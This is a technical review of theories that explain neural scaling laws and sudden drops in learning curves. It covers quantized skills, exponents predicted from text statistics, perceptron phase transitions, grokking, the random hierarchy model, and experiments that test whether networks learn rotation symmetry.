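The shape of the learning curve depends on the feature frequencies. With m equally common features, the error is about e^(−n/m), which isn't a power law. Word frequencies, however, roughly follow Zipf's law, where frequency falls as a power of rank. If p_k is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), which is about n^(−0.091) for α = 0.1. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning. It never generalises to a feature it hasn't seen, but it may still capture a real reason for power laws.

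In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace features with skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. They call these skills quanta because a network either has one or doesn't. They assume that a network learns a skill once its training set contains a fixed number τ of examples that use it, and they cite grokking as a precedent for such a threshold.

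1. If skill k is useful in a share p_k of examples, proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the training set contains about n·p_k examples of it.
2. The network has learned every skill for which n·p_k is at least τ. The rarest of these has rank K, which is proportional to (n/τ)^(1/(1+α)).
3. The network still fails on examples that need a rarer skill. Adding up k^(−(1+α)) for all k above K shows that their share is proportional to K^(−α).
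4. Substituting K gives an error proportional to (n/τ)^(−α/(1+α)), the same exponent as Hutter's.

With α = 1 the exponent is one half. If τ is 100, the numbers are:

| Training examples | Skills learned | Test examples that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16,450 | 10 | 5.8% |
| 1.645 million | 100 | 0.60% |
| 164.5 million | 1,000 | 0.061% |

Each hundredfold increase in data cuts the error about tenfold, although the network learns every skill abruptly. Learning the tenth skill removes about 10% of the remaining error, and learning the hundredth removes 1%. More generally, learning skill k removes a fraction of roughly α/k, so only the first few steps would stand out from the variation between runs.

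When training sets are drawn at random, a larger τ makes each step more abrupt. In Hutter's model, a single example is enough to learn a feature (τ = 1). Raising the chance that the training set contains enough examples of a given feature from 10% to 90% then takes 22 times as much data, so the step is gradual. With τ = 100, the same increase takes only about 1.3 times as much data.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to repeated text. Repeating a corpus adds no new rare skills, so extra weights should help less when there is little distinct text.

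### Evidence for and against discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues first built a task where the skills were certain to exist. In each of 500 subtasks, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones, and extra bits showed which subtask applied. The subtasks had Zipf frequencies with α = 0.4, for which the theory predicts a learning-curve exponent of 0.29. The researchers trained networks on 10,000 to 5 million examples. Each subtask had a rough threshold in training-set size, below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. The networks learned common subtasks before rare ones, and their average loss fell smoothly.

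*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps or data. The model also predicts that loss falls faster with model size (exponent α) than with data (exponent α/(1+α)). The same paper's rival Domino model predicts equal exponents, which seems closer to published measurements.

In the newest study, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 similar bit-counting tasks and tracked the loss on each one. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median task.

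They also studied tasks that combine two skills, where the answer is 0 only if two hidden bits are both 1. The first skill computes a bit specific to the task, and the second computes a bit that all the tasks share. A network that has learned only the first skill can predict the answer when that bit is 0 but does no better than chance when it is 1, so on average half a bit of uncertainty remains. In one task, the loss levelled off near that value, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared skill. These changes happened over training time, so they support the idea of discrete skills but not the assumption that each skill needs a fixed number of distinct examples.

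Minniti and colleagues also found that the order of learning depends on more than frequency. In their theory, a network first learns the skill with the highest ratio of usefulness to difficulty, and learning one skill can make another easier. The network learned simpler tasks first when the harder tasks that built on them were only slightly more common, but it learned most of the harder tasks directly when they were five times as common. The same task can therefore break down into different skills depending on the training data, which makes a fixed list of skills hard to defend.

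The evidence is weaker for natural language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia, a public family of language models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved over several sizes. They explain the gradual cases by assuming that most predictions use many skills. This lets the theory fit almost any smooth curve, so the gradual cases hardly test it. The abrupt cases could be noise, because each size was trained only once, and they concern model size instead of n. The losses also didn't split into a solved group and an unsolved group, as they would if each token needed just one skill.

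They then looked for the skills themselves by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouping those that would push the model's weights in similar directions during training. The tokens in one group, for instance, continued a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that the size of a group would fall as its rank to the power −1.08, and the measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the theory, but the test is very loose, because the uncertainty allows α to be anything from 0.04 to 0.44, which corresponds to learning-curve exponents from 0.04 to 0.31.

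*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training and that the quanta they find often don't correspond to interpretable skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but its model suggests that networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel. A skill that appears suddenly may also not be a single unit. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes how several smoothly improving skills can combine to produce a jump, much as gradual gains on individual tokens can produce a jump in an exact-match score. Michaud and colleagues themselves say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

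### Predicting the exponent from text

Most of these theories explain a power law but don't predict its exponent for a real dataset, because nobody knows the dimension of the manifold or the frequencies of the skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, instead uses two quantities that can be measured in text.

1. Tokens close together in a text are more strongly correlated than tokens far apart. For each distance t, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues tabulated how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance than chance would predict, and measured the strongest pattern in the table. Its strength fell as t^(−β).
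2. Counts from n tokens of text have a random error proportional to 1/√n. The correlation at distance t stands out from this noise only if t^(−β) is larger than about n^(−1/2). The longest usable distance is therefore proportional to n^(1/(2β)).
3. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the next token when the previous t tokens are known. It approaches its limit as t^(−γ).
4. If the network quickly learns to use everything within the longest usable distance, its loss above the limit is proportional to that distance to the power −γ. This gives n^(−γ/(2β)).

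For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. The learning curves of transformers trained from scratch on these texts agreed with both predictions within the uncertainty over most of the measured range.

The theory also predicts how the loss depends on the number of preceding tokens, t. Using twice as many should take 2^(2β) times as much training text, or about 3.4 times for TinyStories. When Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues divided the amount of text, n, by t^(2β) and multiplied each loss by t^γ, the curves for different t fell onto a single curve. This is much less likely to happen by luck than a match to one slope.

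No constant in the formula is fitted to the learning curve, but the prediction depends on trained models as well as raw text. Counting can't give the conditional entropy for long contexts, because almost every long context is unique, so γ was estimated from the losses of the language models trained on the most text. Several model designs, including some that aren't transformers, gave the same value, which makes it more likely to be a property of the text.

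The tests also cover only distances up to a few tens of tokens, while current models use contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. The rescaling applies to the whole loss, with no floor subtracted, so these exponents aren't directly comparable with the larger ones that Besiroglu et al. and Lovelace et al. found after subtracting one.

### A universal exponent of one third

Another theory, from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), attributes the power law to the network's output instead of the data. A language model computes a logit for every token and turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, a function that makes each probability proportional to e raised to the logit. To be nearly certain of one token, the model must give it a logit far above the others. The paper argues that this makes the last part of learning slow.

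Let s be the typical size of the logits, and suppose that s is already large but still far below its ideal value. The model is then unsure only about inputs whose two best answers have nearly equal logits. The share of such inputs shrinks as 1/s, and so does the loss above its floor. The slope of the loss with respect to s is therefore proportional to 1/s². Training increases s at a rate proportional to this slope, so after a training time T

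ds/dT ∝ 1/s², which gives s ∝ T^(1/3) and loss ∝ T^(−1/3)

Training time here means the number of steps, weighted by the learning rate. If the target distributions are peaked, the data affect the power law's constant factor but not its exponent. In a one-layer network, Liu and colleagues varied the peakedness of the targets about a thousandfold. With flat targets the loss fell almost exponentially, and with peaked ones it approached a power law with the predicted exponent. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent when the softmax is inside a transformer's attention, the part that selects which earlier tokens to use.

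Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the argument from training steps to data. In single-pass training, the amount of data n grows with the number of steps, so Liu and Gore expect the loss to fall as n^(−1/3) too. For four Pythia models, fits that left the exponent free gave values between 0.31 and 0.37 for training time. The data exponents from the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, originally 0.28 and later corrected to 0.37, lie on either side of one third. In their own fits to those experiments, Liu and Gore left out the runs with the least training data, arguing that the law holds only for well-trained models.

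The extension to data works only for a single pass. If a model makes many passes over a fixed training set, T keeps growing while n doesn't, and the theory doesn't predict the final error. Liu and Gore accept this and conclude that pretraining may be limited more by the number of steps than by the amount of distinct text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues studied the opposite case, where data was the limit, so both theories could be right, one about training steps and the other about the amount of data. Liu and Gore suggest instead that exponents depend on the data early in training, while predictions are still fairly flat, and settle at one third later.

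In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) provide evidence both for and against universality. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a graph with 8,192 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. The loss still fell as a power of n, with an exponent of about 0.75, and the squared error of this fit was 1/24 that of the best exponential fit.

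A power law in the data is therefore not necessary. Hutter's analysis offers a possible reason. Estimating probabilities from random outcomes adds a term to the loss that falls as 1/n even when all features are equally common, and this gradual estimation does not require discrete skills.

But the exponents differed from one third. That isn't surprising for the random walks, because each point has about 13 equally likely neighbours on average, so the correct distributions are far from peaked. The result for language is harder to explain. Barkeshli and colleagues trained on real text and on text generated by progressively simpler models, down to one that chooses each token based only on the previous one. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout. This supports the idea that the exponent depends little on the details of the data, but not that its value is one third.

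### Sudden drops under each theory

The manifold theory rules out a sudden drop in loss in the typical case it describes, where the answer varies smoothly and more data adds only finer detail. Its proven result is only an upper limit on the loss, which a sudden drop would also satisfy. The theory also doesn't cover modular arithmetic, where the inputs are arbitrary symbols and one sum isn't close to another in any useful sense.

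Kernel regression gives a smooth learning curve if the target is spread over many components. If nearly all of the target were in components ranked around 10,000, the network would learn little from 1,000 examples and most of what it needed from around 10,000. Feature learning might also cause an abrupt drop in error, because a network that finds a better representation at some training set size changes its effective kernel there. A theory that assumes a fixed kernel can't rule this out.

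In the sum-of-steps theory, the error on each skill drops suddenly, and the total error falls smoothly only when the skills differ enough in frequency. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) tested this in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, using an artificial grammar. Each class label produces a few symbols, each of which produces further symbols, and a network has to recover the label from the final string. When all the rules of the grammar were equally common, the error followed an S-shaped curve, with most of the fall near one training-set size. When the rules at one level had Zipf frequencies, the error improved little over a long initial stretch, then followed a power law with Hutter's exponent.

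By contrast, a network trained to predict the next token in the same kind of grammar learned the hierarchy one level at a time. The frequencies of the rules affected the details of the curve but not its overall exponent.

The theory based on text correlations also has a threshold for each distance, but each threshold is gradual, which makes it what physicists call a crossover. The curves for different distances have the same shape after rescaling, so the bend in each curve spans the same factor of n and doesn't sharpen as the distance grows.

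The softmax argument applies only to the later part of training. When Liu and colleagues started their one-layer network with large weights, the loss dropped sharply at first and only later followed the one-third law.

One could test the manifold theory against the sum-of-steps theory by rebalancing a dataset so that all its skills are equally common and equally hard. The average error should then fall over a narrow range of n if it is a sum of steps, but keep following a power law if the network is filling a manifold whose dimension hasn't changed. Doing this with natural text would require a reliable list of skills, which the groups of tokens that Michaud and colleagues found are still far from providing.

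## Theories that predict a threshold number of examples

Around 1990, physicists found sudden drops in the learning curves of networks simple enough to solve exactly. In some of these models, the error drops suddenly to zero at a specific number of examples, even though the task has no separate skills to learn. Later models include networks with hidden layers, and in one of them the network learns an invariance from its data when the training set reaches a predictable size.

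### A perceptron with binary weights

A perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +1 or −1, and a "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels n random examples. A "student" perceptron must find the teacher's weights from these examples. In 1990 the physicist Géza Györgyi calculated that, for large N, the student's error drops abruptly to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight.

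The jump results from a competition between the number of wrong students and the speed at which examples eliminate them.

1. Let R be the share of weights on which student and teacher agree minus the share on which they disagree. The two give different answers to a random new input with probability E(R) = arccos(R)/π.
2. The number of students with a given R is about e^(N·S(R)), where S(R) is the entropy, S(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1+R)·ln(1+R) + (1−R)·ln(1−R)]. It falls from ln 2 at R = 0 to zero at R = 1, where the only student is an exact copy of the teacher.
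3. A student with error E fits one random example with probability 1 − E, and all n of them with probability (1 − E)^n.
4. The expected number of students with a given R that fit every example is therefore e^(N·S(R))·(1 − E(R))^n. It falls below one when n/N exceeds S(R) divided by −ln(1 − E(R)).

| Weights the student has right | Error on new inputs | Examples per weight needed to eliminate all such students |
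|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 33% | 1.39 |
| 85% | 25% | 1.45 |
| 95% | 14% | 1.28 |
| 99% | 6% | 0.85 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 0.39 |

The examples eliminate students that are almost right early. There are few of them, and even a small share of wrong weights causes many mistakes, because the error grows as the square root of that share. The last wrong students to be eliminated have about 85% of their weights right. Once they are gone, the error in this calculation jumps from about 25% to zero.

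Lyuu and Rivin's *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* gives the exact threshold for this count as 1.44797 examples per weight. Below it the expected number of wrong students grows exponentially with N, and above it the number shrinks towards zero. The actual jump comes earlier, because a few unusual training sets leave huge numbers of wrong students and inflate the average. Györgyi's value describes a typical training set, but it relied on a method from physics that mathematicians had not justified. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, by Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), proved the underlying formula and put the jump at about 1.249. No method could lower the threshold below 1, because each label supplies at most one bit and the teacher's weights contain N bits.

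*The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) gave the first rigorous proof that perceptrons undergo a transition, in the strict sense, to perfect generalisation. At 2.0821 examples per weight, the probability that any perceptron other than the target still fits all the examples shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of weights.

### Getting stuck above the threshold

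A student may fail to generalise even when the examples determine the answer. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes a calculation by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby for a student that trains with strong random noise. The student settles where the free energy

F(R) = (n/N)·E(R) − T·S(R)

is lowest, T being the strength of the noise. The first term favours students with few errors, and the second favours values of R that many students share. When the noise is strong, only n/(N·T) matters. Below 1.69, the lowest point lies at an imperfect student, whose error is still about 30% just before the jump. Above 1.69, it lies at the perfect student.

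However, the imperfect student remains a local minimum of F until n/(N·T) reaches 2.08. A student that starts in this metastable state can stay there for a long time, just as water can remain liquid below its freezing point. Something similar could delay generalisation in larger networks, although this model has no separate stage in which the student first memorises its examples.

A related gap exists for practical algorithms when there is no noise. Barbier and colleagues analysed generalized approximate message passing, an efficient method that repeatedly refines its estimates of all the weights at once. It finds the teacher only above about 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the examples determine the weights, but no known efficient method finds them, and Barbier and colleagues tend to think none exists.

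They found a wider gap for a rule that answers +1 when the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeds a fixed level. With the level set so that both answers are equally common, the best possible learner goes from guessing to perfect accuracy at exactly one example per weight, while message passing needs about 1.566 examples per weight. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with considerably more examples. A critical dataset size measured on trained networks can therefore be well above the number of examples the task requires.

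### Continuous weights

The jump depends on the weights being discrete. With continuous weights, there are always wrong students arbitrarily close to the teacher. The share of students within a small angle θ of the teacher is roughly proportional to θ^N. A student at that angle makes errors on a fraction θ/π of new inputs, so it fits n examples with probability about e^(−nθ/π). The product θ^N·e^(−nθ/π) is largest at θ = πN/n, which gives an error of N/n. The error therefore halves each time the number of examples doubles, with no sudden drop at the end.

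This estimate gives the right exponent but not the right constant. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) derives the same 1/n law for smooth training errors and continuous weights, and shows that perceptrons with discrete weights can improve abruptly. Barbier and colleagues also found a smooth learning curve for a teacher whose weights were either zero or drawn from a normal distribution. For discrete weights, *Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space* reports that the number of examples needed for perfect learning grows without limit as the number of allowed weight values increases.

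One theory can thus produce both kinds of learning curve. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues make this point in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, with bounds that allow both phase transitions and power laws. The weights of deep networks are normally continuous for practical purposes, so a sudden drop in their error needs another cause.

### Hidden units that switch

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, found such a cause in the hidden units, the elements between a network's input and output. In their first model, the correct answer depends on a single direction in a space of 150 input dimensions. If z is the position of an input along that direction, the answer is

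y = z − 0.3·(z³ − 3z)

The network has 700 hidden units with continuous weights, and it trains with random noise until its behaviour stops changing. Rubin and colleagues followed the overlap between each unit's weights and the correct direction, and identified three phases:

- With little data or strong noise, the overlaps form a bell curve around zero. This phase connects smoothly to the kernel regime.
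- Past a threshold, some units jump to an overlap close to 1 or −1 while the rest stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare these units to the droplets that form in a condensing vapour.
- With still more data, all the units align with the correct direction.

The threshold depends on u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN), where d is the number of input dimensions, N the number of hidden units, σ² the strength of the noise and σₐ² the average sum of the squared output weights when there are no training data. For this task, the transition comes at u ≈ 30.2. Halving σ² has the same effect on u as doubling n, and Rubin and colleagues varied the noise in their main experiment. As they enlarged the network, the input and the training set together, the change became sharper and settled near σ² = 0.18. This is good evidence for a true transition, although the change with n is a prediction from the formula.

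The transition can also save a lot of data. A kernel treats all of the roughly 500,000 cubic patterns in 150 dimensions alike, so it would need about that many examples to learn the cubic part of the answer. The network started to learn it from 3,000. The linear part of the answer is easy to learn and points the hidden units in the correct direction, which they can then use to learn the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues say that proving this saving in general needs further work.

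The theory explains less about grokking. Rubin and colleagues replaced sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs to make the equations solvable. This removes the difference between training error and test error, so the equations cannot describe a network that fits its training set but does poorly on test data. Rubin and colleagues did observe that difference in experiments with finite training sets.

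Their second model, modular addition, is trained on the entire addition table, so it can't be used to find a minimum number of training examples. It shows that units can switch abruptly while the error changes gradually, because the error depends on the proportion of units that have switched. As the noise fell from 0.227 to 0.175, more weight patterns switched and the network's error shrank by about 30%.

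### A solvable model of the delay

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, modelled the delay between fitting the training set and generalising. They assumed that earlier layers had already separated two classes of examples, and studied only the final classifier. In the simplest version, each example is a number. Positive examples lie above g and negative ones below −g, and the classifier has one adjustable value, the boundary b. Without extra penalties on the weights, training moves the boundary according to

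b(t) = x̄ + (b₀ − x̄)·e^(−t)

where b₀ is the starting position and x̄ is the average of all the training inputs. Take g = 1, b₀ = 21 and x̄ = 0.7, and suppose that the smallest positive training example is at 6. The boundary passes 6 at t = 1.34, after which the classifier makes no mistakes on its training set. It enters the gap between the classes only at t = 4.21. In between, it still gets any new positive example between 1 and the boundary wrong.

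Just before the boundary enters the gap at a time t₀, the test error is proportional to t₀ − t, so the critical exponent is 1. When the examples fill two balls in D dimensions, the error is proportional to (t₀ − t)^((D+1)/2), which gives an exponent of 5 in nine dimensions. Because the error reaches zero without a jump, physicists call this a continuous or second-order transition. The transition happens at a definite time because the classes have hard edges. If a few examples of each class could lie anywhere in the gap, the error would not reach exactly zero.

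The number of examples affects the probability that the classifier generalises perfectly. The boundary finally settles at x̄, so perfect generalisation requires x̄ to lie between −g and g. For the distribution that Žunkovič and Ilievski chose, with two examples per class, the probability is 1 − (1 + 2g)·e^(−4g), which is 20% for g = 0.1 and 73% for g = 0.5. With k examples per class, x̄ is typically about 1/√(2k) from zero when k is large. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% then takes about 170 times as many examples, so the improvement with training-set size is a gradual crossover.

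Long delays were also rare in the model. Random training sets usually contain examples close to the gap, so Žunkovič and Ilievski had to shift the training examples away from it to get a clear delay. They suggest that this helps explain why realistic tasks seldom show grokking. The many-dimensional version qualitatively reproduced the critical exponent and the distribution of delays that they found when they trained a more complex model to predict rule 30, which sets the next state of each cell in a row from the current states of that cell and its two neighbours.

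### Modular addition outside the kernel regime

Neither of these theories gives the number of examples a network needs to learn modular addition from part of the addition table. *Why Do You Grok?* proves limits for a network with one hidden layer, both inside and outside the kernel regime.

The limit for the kernel regime follows from a symmetry of training. Nothing in the network initially indicates which symbol stands for which number, so if the symbols were renamed at random, the table would be exactly as hard to learn. With n examples, a kernel method can produce only weighted sums of n fixed functions. Unless n is at least some constant fraction of the p² entries, these sums cannot come close to all the renamed tables at once, and the average squared error stays at least half as large as that of a network that outputs zero for everything.

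Outside the kernel regime, far fewer examples are enough. The paper proves that a network generalises from about p^(5/3) examples, up to logarithmic factors, if it fits them by a wide enough margin and its largest weight stays small. The fraction of the table needed therefore shrinks as p^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, it is 21% for p = 113 and 12% for p = 613. Experiments with six primes in this range agreed with the predicted growth. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds such a network, but training with a tiny penalty on the largest weight did find one.

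The similarity measure that the network effectively used hardly changed until after the network had fitted the training set, and then it changed a lot. This supports Zhao's explanation of grokking as a late exit from the kernel regime. Starting from smaller weights made the network leave that regime earlier and could eliminate the delay, but also slowed learning. The delay therefore depends on how training proceeds, while the saving in examples comes from feature learning.

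These results are bounds, so they don't establish a sharp threshold. The limit on kernels concerns squared error, and a network can have a large squared error even if its highest-scoring answer is always right. The bound of p^(5/3) may also be well above the true minimum, since counting equations suggested that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to p. The bound is harder to reconcile with the finite-size test by Bi and colleagues, where the boundary stayed near 40% of the table. If the boundary had followed p^(5/3), that fraction would have halved between p = 53 and p = 397. Their fixed limit on training steps may partly explain the discrepancy.

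### The random hierarchy model

In modular addition, the invariances are almost the same as the rule. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task in which one can measure an invariance separately and predict how many examples a network needs to learn it. The paper's random hierarchy model is an artificial grammar like the one in the previous section. It imitates how a picture of an animal consists of a face and a body, the face of eyes and a nose, and the eyes of edges, with several versions of each part.

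The model generates each input from its label:

1. Choose one of n_c classes.
2. Replace the class with a group of s high-level features. Each class has m such groups, and the model picks one at random.
3. Replace each of those features with a group of s features from the level below, again picking one of m versions at random.
4. Repeat until there have been L rounds of replacement. The input is the resulting string of s^L symbols.

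The m versions of a feature are synonyms, because exchanging one for another never changes the label. The rules that link features to their versions are random but fixed for the whole task, and no group of symbols is a version of two different features. The training data contain only the final strings and their labels.

Suppose there are 8 classes and 8 symbols at each level, with m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. Each input is then a string of 8 symbols. Generating it takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, each among 8 versions, so each class contains 8⁷ = 2,097,152 inputs and the whole task contains 16,777,216. Exchanging synonyms at all three levels can turn any input in a class into any other, so a learner that already knew every synonym would need only 8 examples, one for each class.

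Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep convolutional networks on random samples and recorded the smallest training set for which the error was below a tenth of that from guessing. Over many versions of the task, this size was close to

n* = n_c·m^L

which is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 in the example, or 0.024% of all the inputs. Fully connected networks gave similar results if they had more than L layers. Networks with only two layers needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed far more examples, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy, so depth without feature learning is not enough.

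### Why synonyms become detectable

A network can identify synonyms from how often they appear with each class. In the example, the first two symbols of an input form one of 64 possible pairs, and each pair is a version of one of 8 higher-level features. Because the rules are random, some features are more common in some classes than in others. All 8 versions of a feature share the same class frequencies, since the choice between them doesn't depend on the class. Two pairs with the same class frequencies are therefore probably synonyms.

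The differences between features are limited. Within one class, 8³ = 512 sequences of choices lead to a pair in the first position, so each of the 64 pairs gets 8 sequences on average. Random variation in this number is about √8, or 35% of the average. This is the signal that distinguishes one feature's versions from another's. The training set adds sampling noise, which depends on how often a given pair appears in a given class:

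| Training examples | Average appearances of a pair in one class | Sampling noise | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 100% | 35% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 35% | 35% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 12.5% | 35% |

If v is the number of symbols at each level, the signal is the square root of m·v/m^L and the noise is the square root of n_c·m·v/n. Setting them equal cancels v and gives n = n_c·m^L, which is 4,096 examples in this case.

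Gradient descent can use this signal. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed the first training step of a simplified network that receives only one pair of symbols. The change in each hidden unit's response to a pair depends only on how often that pair appears with each class, so synonyms get the same response as the sampling noise shrinks. Once a network responds the same way to the lowest-level synonyms, the remaining task has only L − 1 levels. The same formula gives 512 examples for that task in this case, so 4,096 are more than enough for the higher levels.

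As a check, Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of the task in which every group of symbols was equally common in every class. This kept the hierarchy but made it impossible to identify the synonyms by counting. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

### Measuring the learned invariance

Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether trained networks treat synonyms alike by replacing groups of symbols with random synonyms and measuring how much each layer's activity changed. They divided the average squared change by the average squared difference in activity between two unrelated inputs. A ratio near 1 means the layer responds to synonyms as if they were unrelated, and 0 means the swaps do not change its activity.

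With 8 classes, this sensitivity fell at the same training-set size in every layer that became invariant, and the test error fell with it. The second layer became insensitive to exchanges at the lowest level, the third to exchanges one level higher, and so on. The network thus learned the synonyms of all levels together, as the formula for the remaining levels would suggest. It was given no explicit information about synonyms, so it learned this invariance from the data, at a characteristic number of examples.

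Cagnetta and colleagues show that a method that explicitly groups similar responses can identify the lowest-level synonyms with fewer examples than that, about √n_c·m^L, or roughly 1,450 in this case.

The fall in sensitivity looks like a crossover by the physicists' test. When Cagnetta and colleagues divided n by n_c·m^L, the sensitivity curves for tasks of different sizes fell onto a single curve, so the drop spans about the same factor of n in each task and doesn't sharpen as the tasks grow. The theory also suggests a gradual change, because the noise-to-signal ratio is √(n*/n), and reducing it from 2 to ½ takes 16 times as many examples whatever the task's size. The fall in test error might still sharpen, because a correct answer can depend on the network processing every part of the input correctly, but the model does not establish that.

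### Blank space and small deformations

Many invariances of photographs are continuous, unlike synonyms, which are discrete. For example, slightly stretching a picture of a dog changes many pixels but not the label. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) added this kind of invariance to the random hierarchy model by inserting blanks.

In their sparse version, each feature occupies one place in a stretch of s₀ + 1 places, and the others are blank. The feature's position within its stretch doesn't affect the label. A blank produces only blanks at the next level down. With s₀ = 1, s = 2 and L = 3, the input has 64 places, of which 8 contain symbols. Moving a symbol within its stretch is a discrete version of a small deformation, and moving a higher-level feature shifts a whole block of symbols.

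For convolutional networks, the number of examples needed was proportional to

(s₀ + 1)²·n_c·m^L

so one blank per feature multiplies the number by 4, whatever the depth of the hierarchy. Tomasini and Wyart also tested networks that learn separate filters for each position. Their factor was (s₀ + 1)^L, which is 8 for three levels, multiplied by a term that grows roughly as s^(L/2). A likely reason is that only a fraction 1/(s₀ + 1)^L of the places contain symbols. A filter tied to one position therefore sees mostly blanks, whereas a shared filter learns from every position.

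The networks became insensitive to small deformations and to synonyms at the same training-set size. A possible reason, based on the counting argument, is that a shifted copy of a pair has the same class frequencies as the original, just as a synonym does, so a network that groups pairs by their relation to the label also groups the shifted copies. Tomasini and Wyart use this to explain an earlier finding about CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks that were less sensitive to smooth deformations had lower test errors, and both sensitivity and error fell as the training set grew. In their model, the two fall together because both depend on learning the hierarchy.

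### Comparison with natural data

Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 should take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples to learn, assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature. They consider this comparable to what modern networks need. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show that networks learn natural images the way the theory describes, because nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in real photographs and the estimate covers a factor of about 30.

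The shape of the learning curve is a bigger difference. In the random hierarchy model, the error stays high and then falls along an S-shaped curve, while the measured error on photographs follows a power law over a wide range. The model makes all versions of a feature equally common, but Cagnetta and colleagues expected that uneven frequencies could produce several characteristic sizes instead of one. The work on sums of many steps found that Zipf frequencies at one level do turn the S-shaped curve into a power law.

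*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) extends the theory to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. These models can also learn such hierarchies from a number of examples that grows only as a power of the input's length. Favero reports a phase transition in experiments with real images and text, but it occurs during generation, not as the training set grows. A more direct test, which Cagnetta and colleagues propose for language models, would exchange real synonyms in a text and measure how much the model's internal activity changes. Repeating the test for models trained on different amounts of text would show whether the sensitivity falls around a characteristic training-set size.

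## Experiments on extending a rotation to new classes

In the random hierarchy model, networks learned to treat synonyms alike from a training set that included the synonyms with their labels. A harder test leaves some transformed inputs out of the training set. Suppose a network is trained on nine digits at every angle, and on the tenth at every angle except upright. If it has learned that turning a digit doesn't change its label, it should recognise the missing upright images too. There is no particular reason to expect this if it has only learned what each digit looks like at each angle.

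### Nine complete digits and one incomplete one

Perin and Deny (2025), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, ran this test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They made N copies of every image, rotated in equal steps through a full circle, and removed all the upright images of one digit, such as the 5s. They trained on a random 90% of the remaining images and measured accuracy on the other 10%, which had the same mix of digits and angles, and on the removed upright images. They repeated this with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class.

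They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and uses attention to combine them. With eight angles, 45 degrees apart, all three did about as well on the held-out 10% as on the training images. All three did considerably worse on the missing upright images. More than 1,000 passes through the training set didn't improve this, so there was no grokking.

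For all three networks, accuracy on the missing images rose gradually as the number of sampled angles, N, increased. The networks succeeded once the angles were close enough together.

The test is slightly unfair in two ways. First, when the upright 6s are missing from the training set, "9" is a reasonable answer for an upright 6, because the set contains upside-down 9s, which look like 6s. This affects only 6 and 9, but the second problem affects all ten digits. If the training set has no upright 5s, for example, being upright is evidence against 5, and a network that can tell a digit's orientation may use that evidence. Some of the errors could therefore come from a pattern the network learned, and not only from its failure to learn the symmetry.

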